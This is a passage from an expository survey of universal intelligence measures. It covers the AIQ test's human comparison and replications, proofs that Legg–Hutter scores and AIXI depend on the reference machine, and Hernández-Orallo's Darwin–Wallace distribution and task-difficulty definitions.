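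To compare Q-learning with people, the group recruited PhD students, researchers and teaching staff aged 20 to 50 from a university department. Each person did seven exercises, in environments of three to nine cells. The exercise in the smallest environment lasted 20 rounds and the one in the largest lasted 80, and all seven together took 350. The environments were random, but Q-learning faced the same ones as the people, as Insa Cabrera explains in a master's thesis on the project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011).

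The people and the Q-learning program received the same information in different forms. The people read brief instructions and then saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for Good, Evil and themselves. Thicker borders marked the squares they could move to. The program received a string such as 101|000|010, with one group of digits per cell. In this example, Good and the agent are in the first cell and Evil is in the third. The screen did not show people their running total, because Insa Cabrera thought a bad score might discourage some and motivate others.

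| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Q-learning scored slightly higher, but an analysis of variance found no significant difference between the two kinds of subject (p = 0.506). The number of cells had no significant effect either (p = 0.877), and no environment size clearly favoured one side (p = 0.656). With only twenty people, this doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for Q-learning's lead of roughly −0.05 to 0.09. Any advantage people have in this test is therefore small on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the maximum is 1.

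Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil repeated. A sequence of 26 digits, for example, might compress to 19 characters. People and Q-learning both did worse with more complex sequences, but the relation was weaker for people. In separate analyses of the seven environment sizes, the correlation was significant in all seven for Q-learning and in only two for people.

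### Why people did no better

Some features of the experiment favoured Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen its two main settings from 400 combinations, trying each in 1,000 sessions with random environments, while the people had no practice. But each session lasted 10,000 rounds, so the chosen settings may not have been the best ones for exercises of 20 to 80 rounds. People could also remember earlier exercises, while Q-learning started afresh each time, but they had little to carry over because every exercise had new arrows and a new sequence of moves.

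In a later account of the test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to store every situation in its table. Good and Evil kept to a fixed routine whatever the subject did. With three cells, Good, Evil and the subject can be arranged in only 18 ways. The explanation is less convincing for nine cells, where there are 648 arrangements and an exercise of 80 rounds covers at most an eighth of them. Yet Q-learning did no worse in the larger environments.

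Legg and Veness offered a related explanation. They suspected that the environments had a simple random structure, which algorithms handle well compared with humans. The designers had chosen the network of arrows to be fair to other subjects, but it also keeps people from using their knowledge of how things usually behave. Legg and Veness also objected that the test departed considerably from Υ because it no longer drew its environments from a universal machine.

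The screen may also have handicapped people, even though it hid no information. The experiment used only one interface for people, so its results cannot separate the difficulty of predicting Good's moves from the difficulty of keeping track of the symbols and borders. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not believe their class of environments was biased against people, and thought one could even argue that it favored them.

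They mainly blamed the environment distribution. The universal distribution favours very simple patterns, and they thought it made rich interaction impossible even in highly complex environments. They wanted more weight on environments where subjects can build on what they have learned or have to deal with other agents. They also concluded more generally, from their result and from the Perl program that had passed IQ tests, that a test may work well within one kind of subject and still be useless for placing different kinds on one scale.

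This conclusion depends on a judgement from outside the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took its score as evidence against the test rather than as a discovery about people. Q-learning cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, and a score that puts it level with university staff clearly omits much of what people mean by intelligence. This is a serious problem for the test's construct validity, although someone who shares Legg and Hutter's suspicion that humans may not rank far above some learning algorithms could accept the result. The finding is weaker evidence against Υ, since the test used such a narrow set of environments.

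### Reproducing and repairing AIQ

A few years later, in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) of the University of Economics in Prague checked AIQ more thoroughly by repeating the main experiment with newly generated programs. The table shows how much the best scores differed from the originals.

| Agent | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
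| Q(0) | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 | −0.1 | −4.3 |

The margins of error are about 0.6 or 0.7 points for the first four agents and nearly 2 points for MC-AIXI. At 100,000 rounds, the first four all scored about one point lower than in the original experiment, perhaps because the new programs happened to be slightly harder. The larger differences for MC-AIXI are hard to interpret because Legg and Veness had not published its settings. The agents ranked in the same order in both experiments.

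The agents' ranking changed when Vadinský varied the number of symbols, and with it the number of possible actions. Scores fell as the number of actions grew for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI's fell most. This contradicts the original finding that such changes made no qualitative difference. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings were too closely adapted to five symbols. If so, the new ranking results partly from poor tuning, and a fair comparison would require searching for new settings on every machine. Changing the observation size had little effect, as in the original study.

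Such searches take a lot of computation. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI in episodes of 100,000 rounds. The 168 that planned only one round ahead had an average AIQ of 39.8, while the 672 that planned two to five rounds ahead averaged 49.5. Scores differed more between configurations of one agent than they did overall between agents. An AIQ score therefore applies to an algorithm with particular settings, and a low score may only mean that nobody has found good settings. In the journal version of the study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský still judged the test reliable on the whole, but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine.

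In a 2018 paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, Vadinský next examined what the random programs do. He searched 200,000 programs for patterns of code and estimated that about 17% give a purely random reward whatever the agent does. One example is `%.,#`, which writes a random symbol as the reward and reads the agent's action only afterwards. In about another 34%, the reward depends on the action in a trivial way, as in `,+.#`. Much of the code in longer programs was also pointless. About 74% of programs contained instructions whose results were overwritten by later ones, so a long program often described a simple environment.

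Random rewards average zero for every agent, so they lower all the learners' scores in the same proportion and waste computing time without changing the ranking. In the trivial programs, an agent only has to find the most rewarding action and repeat it. Freq can do this as well as a more sophisticated agent, which probably helps explain why the overall scores are so close together.

Vadinský's revised test removes some of the pointless code and filters out most of the programs with random rewards, cutting their share from 17% to 4%. The filter raised the average AIQ by 8.7 points at 100,000 rounds even though the agents had not improved, so scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. Filtering out random programs also raised the share of trivial programs to 41%. The revision therefore comes closer to the rule that an agent's actions should always affect its rewards, but it does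 not make the environments much more demanding.

Vadinský (2018) reviewed the field in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* and called AIQ the most suitable practical test then available, despite its limitations. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) applied the revised version to VPG and PPO, two deep reinforcement learning methods in which a neural network learns from rewards. Both scored lower at first than classical Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. With enough training, all three reached comparable maximum scores. Either the newer methods have no advantage in such small environments, or the test has too few hard environments to reveal one.

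The original test is hard to run on agents based on large language models because its 10,000 environments, with 100,000 rounds each, require a billion actions, and the agent would normally have to run its model for every one. The AIQ Benchmark in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) is a different test with a similar name. Its subtests follow those of the WAIS-IV, an IQ test for adults, and include a vocabulary test of 184 items that favours rare English words.

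## 2009–2026: Proofs that the score depends on the reference machine

AIQ's results came from a single programming language, and theory does little to guarantee that another language would rank the agents the same way. Under the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python, where the same constant limits the difference for every string. If a string's shortest program has ten million bits, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

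Υ, however, weights each environment by 2^−K(μ), so a shift of c bits in K can change the weight by a factor of up to 2^c, which is 1,024 for ten bits. If two environments shift by ten bits in opposite directions, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a million. In the earlier example of the maze and the card game, a shift of two bits was enough to swap agents A and B. For comparison, a one-kilobyte interpreter is 8,192 bits long.

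The theorem guarantees only a weak lower bound on scores. If c is 10, an agent that scores 0.9 on one machine must score at least 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009, on the other.

This problem affects prediction much less. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that the number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes on a computable binary sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. The predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can recover from bad starting assumptions, but an agent may never observe what its other actions would have led to.

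*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the custom in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, but rankings of agents can change with the choice of machine.

### Hibbard's biased machine

Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the machine could affect the ranking. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that it can make almost the whole score depend on one environment, and returned to the subject in a journal article in 2009. He picks any environment and builds a machine that treats programs as follows:

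- The one-bit program 1 runs the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its code on an ordinary machine.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program that has n + 1 zeros added in front. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others have a combined weight of less than 2^−n. If n is 20, an agent's Υ is half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than a millionth from all the others. If the chosen environment is a game of chess against a fixed opponent, Deep Blue outranks the basic learner that Legg and Hutter had placed above it.

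Hibbard also doubted that Occam's razor supports giving shorter programs more weight. Occam's razor favors shorter programs when a predictor is looking for one that explains its data. In Υ, the programs are environments used to test the agent. Longer ones tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more, but the total weight would be infinite if the weights kept growing across infinitely many environments.

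He therefore turned to finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. He cites an estimate that the universe holds no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so a finite model need not be trivial. His measure includes only environments with between L and H states. The lower limit excludes the simple environments that would otherwise dominate the score. The upper limit leaves finitely many environments, so a tester can give the complex ones more weight than the simple ones.

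### A test on which every agent ties

Hibbard then proved a "no free lunch" theorem for this finite model. If no environment returns to an earlier state during the test, and all environments with the same number of states are weighted equally, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, that score is 1/2.

The proof pairs environments that differ in a single reward. One gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, and the other gives 0. The agent is equally likely to reach that state in both, because nothing before it differs, and it never returns to use what it learned there. Each good result therefore has an equally weighted bad one.

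Some critics had argued that no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter had replied that a more general theorem about agents was conceivable, and that such a theorem would suggest their definition was too broad. Hibbard's theorem is about agents, but it doesn't apply to Υ, whose weights favour environments with short descriptions. The ban on repeated states has some physical basis, since by the second law of thermodynamics the universe as a whole doesn't repeat a state either. The theorem's result comes from the equal weights, which make it impossible to predict an environment's future from its past. Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can learn from experience.

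He also asked whether some universal machine could make all agents tie. He thought this was possible if the measure counted every program for an environment instead of only the shortest. Leike and Hutter later built such a machine for the case where only an agent's first m rounds count. Each program begins with a random key of m bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action wherever the key has a 1, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does.

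Hibbard proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with minimum and maximum program lengths and with numbers as actions and observations. Short programs of this kind often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as physical objects do, so the choice is a deliberate bias towards the world people know. The minimum length excludes a one-bit program for chess, but someone could still design a language in which most longer programs also play chess, so the proposal depends on using an ordinary language.

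### A ladder of opponents

Hibbard avoided weights in his 2011 prediction game. An agent's score is the largest m at which it learns to predict every opponent with at most m internal states. He proved that every level m is attainable. A predictor can list all opponents with at most m states, copy the first one left on the list, and cross out any that give a wrong answer. Each mistake shortens the list, so the mistakes must end. He also proved that every finite-state agent has a highest level, because some larger opponent can always evade it.

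No environment can dominate this measure, but a single failure can cap an agent's level. An agent that fails against one opponent with three states gets at most level 2, even if it beats every other opponent with up to a thousand states. There are 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to program an opponent with three states and 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to program one with ten, so nobody could check a level much higher than ten by playing every opponent. Hibbard suggested that an agent might pass by predicting some share of the rounds above one half, which would make the rule less strict but require choosing that share.

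Hibbard's other version ranks opponents by how much computing time they use, and requires an ordered list of time limits. He proposes starting with small limits so that the scale can measure weak agents, but a different order would give the same agent a different number. Both versions test only prediction and leave out environments that involve chance. They replace the choice of a reference machine with the choice of a game and a way of counting resources.

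### Heaven, hell and the first action

Leike and Hutter's 2015 results are more damaging because they apply to AIXI as well as to the measure. Leike and Hutter use discounted rewards, scaled so that an agent's value always lies between 0 and 1. They call the weights on environments a *prior*, and a prior is universal if it gives every environment in their class a weight above zero. So anyone can shrink all the weights in a universal prior by the same factor and give the freed weight to a favourite environment, and the prior will still be universal.

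In their example, the favourite environment is a version of Hutter's heaven and hell that pays 1 in every round of heaven and 0 in every round of hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = 0.999 · (heaven or hell) + 0.001 · ξ

where ξ is the original mixture of all environments. An agent that chooses heaven gets 0.999 plus a little more from ξ, and one that chooses hell gets less than 0.001.

| First action leads to | Agent's value in ξ | Score in ξ′ |
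|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| Heaven | 0.1 | 0.9991 |
| Hell | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Hell | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

No agent with a fixed first action can score between 0.001 and 0.999. That action determines nearly all of the score, and the agent has no evidence about which action is better when it chooses. Its ability in other environments has almost no effect on the score.

The same trick works against AIXI. Whatever AIXI's first action is, a tester can define an environment in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small, AIXI scores at most ε, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. AIXI still has the highest score on the reference machine it was built for.

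### The dogmatic prior

Unlike the first-action example, which changes only the test, Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* changes the agent. They start with any computable policy π, a rule that a program can follow and that fixes one action for every history. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward forever after its first departure. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

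As long as AIXI follows π, it would see the same things in ν as in ξ, so it never gets evidence against ν. With ε = 0.01, the probability AIXI gives to ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), about 99%. AIXI therefore calculates that a different action can earn at most 0.0099 on average. If the expected reward from following π is more than 0.01, AIXI keeps following π.

Suppose an agent must predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI gets a third right, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half. The same kind of prior can keep AIXI playing one slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something.

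Two corollaries concern Υ. If π is close to the worst possible policy, an AIXI built with the matching dogmatic prior follows it long enough to score near the minimum on an ordinary machine. The second corollary uses the dogmatic prior for the test as well. AIXI then has the top score by definition and acts like π for as long as the rewards matter, so π must score almost as high. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

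Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start collecting reward before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and may never gather the evidence that would correct it. A variant of AIXI called BayesExp explores more, and its average reward approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But to do this, BayesExp must take actions that it calculates are likely to lose it a lot of reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter, because no agent could do better from there.

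### Every policy is Pareto optimal

One other claim made for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, didn't depend on the reference machine. Pareto optimality means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property.

Suppose a challenger does better than policy π in some environment. The two must then act differently after some shared history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does, and 0 forever to any other. The challenger does worse than π there, so it cannot match π in every environment. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

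Together with Hibbard's machine, this shows that if two agents do not act at random and differ in value in some environment, the choice of machine can rank either one higher. If A earns more than B in one environment, Hibbard's construction can give that environment half the weight and the rest almost none, so that A scores higher. The buddy environments show that B must also earn more than A in some other environment, and a second machine can favour that one so that B scores higher.

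*From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", because it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. It also says that AIXI is optimal only on average under that prior, which is consistent with the proofs. Its argument supports halving the weight with each extra bit, but does not determine which reference machine to use when counting the bits.

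### The search for a natural machine

One could object that nobody would choose such contrived machines, and that an ordinary one would give sensible results. Making this objection precise requires defining what makes a machine natural.

Hutter had suggested requiring short compilers, so that the chosen machine and a familiar one can each run the other's programs with few extra bits. This rules out some bad machines, such as the one with random keys, which needs m extra bits to run an ordinary program, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million rounds. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. By Leike and Hutter's figures, it needs only −log₂ ε extra bits to run an ordinary program, or 10 bits if ε is 1/1,024. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe π, ε and the ordinary machine, but a policy such as doing nothing has a very short description. Short compilers therefore do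 not guarantee sensible scores. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the familiar machine against which the compilers are measured.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to avoid starting from any particular machine. His example is a string of a million random bits. A natural computer needs a program of about a million bits to print it. A "bad" computer prints it when given the single bit 0, and if the first bit is 1, it runs the remaining bits as the natural computer would. A program of random bits prints the string with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on the natural computer and more than 1/2 on the bad one.

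The bad computer needs only one bit to simulate the natural one, while the natural one needs about a million bits to simulate the bad one. Müller hoped to use this difference to assign each computer a weight. In his model, random input bits make a universal computer simulate another, then another, in an endless random walk. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, a computer's weight would be the share of time the walk spent there, and unnatural computers would have little weight.

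He proved that no such pattern exists by constructing an infinite chain of universal computers in which the i-th imitates the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. The probability of following the chain forever is the product 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. Because the walk can follow the chain forever, it never reaches a stable pattern.

Smaller sets of computers can have stable weights, but someone has to choose the set. Renaming all the outputs of one suitable set gives another that is just as suitable. Müller compared choosing between them to deciding whether to list the particles' positions or their velocities first when describing a box of gas. Neither order is more correct, but they produce different strings, which can have different complexities. He concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he supports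 the wider conclusion with a persuasive analogy.

More recent work hasn't identified a natural machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights on machines. This narrows the search but leaves open which weights to allow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assumes one fixed reference machine. That is harmless for results that hold on any machine, but an agent's score depends on which machine is chosen.

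### Symmetry between reward and punishment

One could also exclude machines with particular biases instead of looking for the best machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards range from −1 to 1. They give every environment a mirror image in which all rewards change sign, and every agent a *dual* that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. One can make any machine symmetric by starting every program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards, much as Legg and Veness did with an extra bit in AIQ.

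On a symmetric machine, an agent's dual has the same score with the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0. An equal punishment in the mirror-image environment cancels any reward it collects by luck. An agent that reliably seeks punishment has a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as answering them all correctly. They suggest that the absolute value of the score would be an equally valid measure.

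Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that two versions of the condition are equivalent. The weaker version requires only that agents which are their own duals score 0, while the stronger requires every agent and its dual to have opposite scores. The proof combines an agent and its dual into one agent that behaves as if it had tossed a coin at the start to choose which of the two to act as throughout. This combined agent is its own dual, so it scores 0 under the weaker version. Its score is also the average of the two original scores, so those scores must be opposite.

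Symmetry removes the effect of the heaven-or-hell example because the mirror image has the same weight and punishes the first action that the original rewards, and an agent that has seen no rewards yet can't tell which one it is in. But symmetry does not remove Hibbard's bias towards chess. An agent can learn from the rewards whether it is supposed to win or lose, so a good player that can do this would do well in both versions. A symmetric reference machine can still give chess and its mirror image nearly all the weight.

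Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, since a tester who wants to measure chess ability can pick a machine on which chess programs are short. This is reasonable if the tester announces the choice, but it gives up on one universal score. Alexander and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, any weighted average of an agent's performance over many environments equals its performance in a single, specially constructed environment. The mathematical form of a measure therefore can't show whether it tests a wide range of abilities, because that depends on which environments have substantial weight.

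### Exact scores on almost symmetric machines

Υ is normally impossible to calculate, but small departures from symmetry make some exact values available. In 2024, Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, built machines that are symmetric except for one environment μ and its mirror image. If μ has a complexity of 1 and its mirror image a complexity of 2, all other environments cancel out for an agent that ignores rewards, and its score is

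Υ(π) = (1/2 − 1/4) · V(π, μ) = V(π, μ)/4

If μ gives a reward of 0.8 at the start and none afterwards, whatever the agent does, then every agent that ignores rewards scores 0.2 on this machine and 0 on a fully symmetric one.

Alexander and Pedersen also apply the formula to a "Garden of Eden". The agent receives 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1% chance of taking that action in each round, and another has a 99% chance. After ten rounds, the first still has its reward with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, and the second with probability 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. In an endless game, both eventually lose the reward with probability 1, so both score 0.

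For any finite number of rounds, the first agent is clearly the better choice. Alexander and Pedersen restore the difference by measuring intelligence in hyperreal numbers, which include quantities greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They acknowledge that discounting later rewards would also work, though Legg and Hutter had reasons to avoid it. They expect some readers to object that their machine is too contrived to matter, but conjecture that more familiar machines have similar paradoxes. They can't give an example, because the contributions of the other environments don't conveniently cancel on a familiar machine.

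### Bennett's objection to scoring software

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, generalizes from Leike and Hutter's proofs to argue that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective. A program does nothing until an interpreter runs it, and it can behave differently under different interpreters. Bennett compares the separation of software from hardware to Descartes' separation of mind from body.

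This is a fair warning about scoring source code, but Υ measures behaviour. Two computers that take the same actions after every history get the same Υ, however they work internally. The reference machine in Leike and Hutter's proofs determines the weights on environments, either in the test or in AIXI's calculations, and need not be the hardware that runs the agent.

Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment and describes both in a fixed vocabulary of statements that can be true or false. He replaces simplicity with *weakness*, which means preferring, among the rules that give the correct outputs, the one compatible with the most possible statements. He argues that, for a fixed vocabulary, no other criterion lets an agent learn from fewer examples. The result assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, which Bennett defends on the ground that nothing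 in the environment favors one goal over another. But equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and the tasks being weighted depend on the vocabulary. Bennett addresses this dependence by also searching for the best vocabulary, but the ideal one includes every possible statement, and he accepts that no real system could use it.

### Do ordinary machines disagree?

The proofs rule out a ranking of agents that holds on every universal machine. They don't show that two programming languages in everyday use would rank any particular pair of agents differently. The invariance theorem only sets an upper limit of 2^c on the factor by which two languages' weights can differ, and the actual differences may be much smaller. A difference in weights changes the order of two agents only if it favours environments where the lower-ranked agent does better. Ordinary languages would plausibly agree on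 how to rank a learning agent and a random one but disagree about two good learners with similar scores, though nobody has proved either claim.

The variations of AIQ were too similar to BF to settle the matter. A better experiment would draw environments from several very different languages, retune the same agents for each one, and then score them.

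## 2011–2017: Universal psychometrics and the search for a better distribution

A tester can weight environments by something other than the length of their programs, instead of looking for a natural reference machine. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues proposed filling environments with other agents and setting the weights through a kind of evolution. Hernández-Orallo later grouped tasks by the length of their simplest good solution. Both ideas became part of the programme the researchers called universal psychometrics.

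Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues outlined the programme in a 2012 report. Hernández Orallo, Dowe and Hernández Lloreda presented it in the journal article *Universal psychometrics* (2014), and Hernández-Orallo expanded it into the book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). Douglas Detterman, who had wanted to give computers IQ tests, praised the book and agreed that nobody could yet measure different intelligences on a common scale.

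### Subjects, tasks and abilities

A *subject* is any member of the machine kingdom that an examiner can test. It may be an animal, a program, a swarm, or a person with pen and paper, whom Dowe and Hernández-Orallo count as a hybrid. In *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) describes both subjects and tasks as interactive machines. A *task* may involve chance and have many instances. In the task "relative numerousness", the subject must pick the smaller of two quantities, and choosing between five dots and eight is one instance. A subject that always picks the left-hand group will get some instances right, but to solve the task it needs a *policy*, a rule of behaviour, that gives acceptable results across the instances.

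An *ability* is a collection of tasks with weights and a scoring system. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want to define the ability first and derive the test from the definition. They compare the usual practice in psychology to making early thermometers before anyone had defined temperature exactly. A *universal test* gives every subject the same task through an interface that suits that subject. Comparative psychologists already do something similar with animals, but The Conversation's article points out that comparing species does not produce a scale that works without a human baseline.

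### Environments full of other agents

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) object that environments drawn from a universal distribution almost never contain other agents. They write that testing intelligence in such environments might be like testing agents for Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills. Realistic physics would not fix the problem, since a three-dimensional world can also lack other agents. Copying a child's surroundings would tie the test to humans and make it useless for measuring intelligence far above the human level.

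Their alternative is the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It starts with a base environment μ and m agents, all weighted by simplicity:

p(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^−K(μ) × 2^−K(π₁) × … × 2^−K(π_m)

A 10-bit environment with two agents of 5 and 7 bits has a weight of 2⁻²², or about one in four million. The agents then interact, and after each step any of them may die. One possible rule for the probability of dying is

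d(R) = δ · (1 − R)/2 + ε

where R is the agent's average reward so far, between −1 and 1, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, agents with average rewards of 1, 0 and −1 die with probabilities of 0.001, 0.051 and 0.101 per step. If those averages stay the same, their chances of surviving 50 steps are about 95%, 7% and 0.5%.

New agents replace the dead ones. Occasionally a new base environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so specialising in one environment doesn't help for long. After i steps, successful agents are more common than at the start, and their new frequencies replace the factors 2^−K(π) in the formula, giving the Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree i. Sophisticated agents should become more likely as i grows, just as mammals are more likely on Earth now than in the Precambrian.

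The process has no genes, mutation or reproduction. Every agent has the same body, so an agent can become more common only through its behaviour. In nature, by contrast, many species outnumber humans although their individual members adapt poorly.

### How much the starting agents matter

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives "infinitely many definitions" of intelligence, because a tester has to choose reference machines for environments and agents, the number of agents, the number of steps, the rule for dying, and how often the environment changes. They also note that for any Darwin–Wallace distribution, there is a reference machine whose universal distribution roughly matches it. Their proposal therefore still requires choosing a bias, but it gives a reason for the choice, which Hibbard's chess machine does not.

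How much the starting weights matter depends on where replacements come from, and the proposal allows two sources. If each replacement is a fresh draw from the starting distribution, an agent's eventual share is proportional to its starting weight times its average lifetime. With the numbers above, the best possible agent lasts 1,000 steps on average and the worst about 10, so selection can change their relative weights by a factor of about 100. This is enough to offset a difference of less than seven bits of complexity. An agent that takes 60 bits to describe would remain extremely rare however well it did.

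If replacements instead come from the current distribution, an agent's advantage compounds. An agent with a death rate of 0.001, in a population with an average rate of 0.051, gains about 5% per step on a typical rival, so it makes up a disadvantage of 50 bits in about 710 steps. But this calculation tracks probabilities, and a simulation with a few thousand agents would almost certainly not include such a rare agent at the start. Without mutation, it could not appear later.

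The exact distribution is uncomputable, and computable versions would take far too much computation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest using artificial selection. Testers would put agents of unknown ability in a shared environment, keep those with the best average rewards, add new ones, and use the survivors to build the next test. This process could continue beyond human intelligence because it needs no human judges. But each agent's result depends on the other agents in the environment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that a highly intelligent agent might do worse in an early test than a less intelligent one, and suggest that testers could bring it back later.

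### Experiments with competition and cooperation

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) reports small experiments from 2012 in which several agents shared the world of cells and arrows. In this version, Good and Evil left rewards and penalties in the cells they visited, and these halved in size every round until an agent collected them. Agents in the same cell split the reward. The learning algorithms were Q-learning and its relatives SARSA and QV-learning. The other agents were the random agent, the follower and the oracle from the earlier tests of Q-learning. Each test used 100 environments of nine cells.

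| Agents competing | Rounds | Average reward of the three learners |
|---|---|---|
| None (each agent alone) | 10,000 | Close to the follower's, which was just over 0.5 |
| All six | 10,000 | As low as the random agent's |
| The learners and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| Only the learners | 100,000 | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning about 0.1 |

Each extra agent can multiply the number of situations in a learner's table by nine. Adding five agents to a nine-cell world can raise the number from 648 to as many as 38 million, so the learner rarely meets the same situation twice.

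In a cooperative version, each agent received the average of everyone's rewards. With the random agent present, the learners did even worse than in competition, because their rewards depended on other agents' moves as well as their own. Without the random agent, they did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA gained the most. In another test, a pair of Q-learning agents competed against a pair of SARSA agents. The pairs did not differ significantly, but within each pair one agent typically averaged about 0.13 while the other stayed close to 0.

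Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the Darwin–Wallace distribution may not need many generations to become demanding, since even unintelligent agents made the learners' scores fall sharply. The experiments show that adding other agents makes the task harder, but they are weak evidence that the task tests social ability. Nobody can cooperate with a random agent or read its intentions, and the researchers say that it acts as noise. A flickering light in each cell would have enlarged the learners' tables in much the same way. The researchers also note that algorithms which do not store each situation separately might give different results.

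They suggest repeating the test with people, and guess that people would cope where the learners' performance collapsed. People and Q-learning had tied earlier, so such a result would separate them, but it might only show that people are better at ignoring distractions. With other agents present, the random agent also averaged slightly below 0 because the others took most of the positive rewards, so 0 no longer marked random behaviour.

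### Difficulty as the length of a solution

In his note on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo disputes Legg and Hutter's claim that Υ extends the C-test to active environments. What makes a letter series difficult is the complexity of its solution, while Υ's weights depend on the complexity of the task. Hernández-Orallo instead defines a task's difficulty as the length of the simplest policy that does well enough:

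h(μ) = the smallest L(π) among all policies π for which E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε

L(π) is the length of the policy in bits, R is its result on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an agent that always turns left in a certain maze earns 0.95. The maze's difficulty is then at most the length of that rule in bits, however many rooms the maze has. Difficulty is lowest for a task that gives full marks whatever the agent does, and infinite for a task that no policy can pass.

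Without the tolerance, one small inefficiency would disqualify an excellent policy. Hernández-Orallo also considered dividing each policy's length by its result and taking the smallest ratio. In his example, a one-bit policy earns 0.42 and a two-bit policy earns 0.78. The ratios are 2.38 and 2.56, so the worse policy would determine the difficulty.

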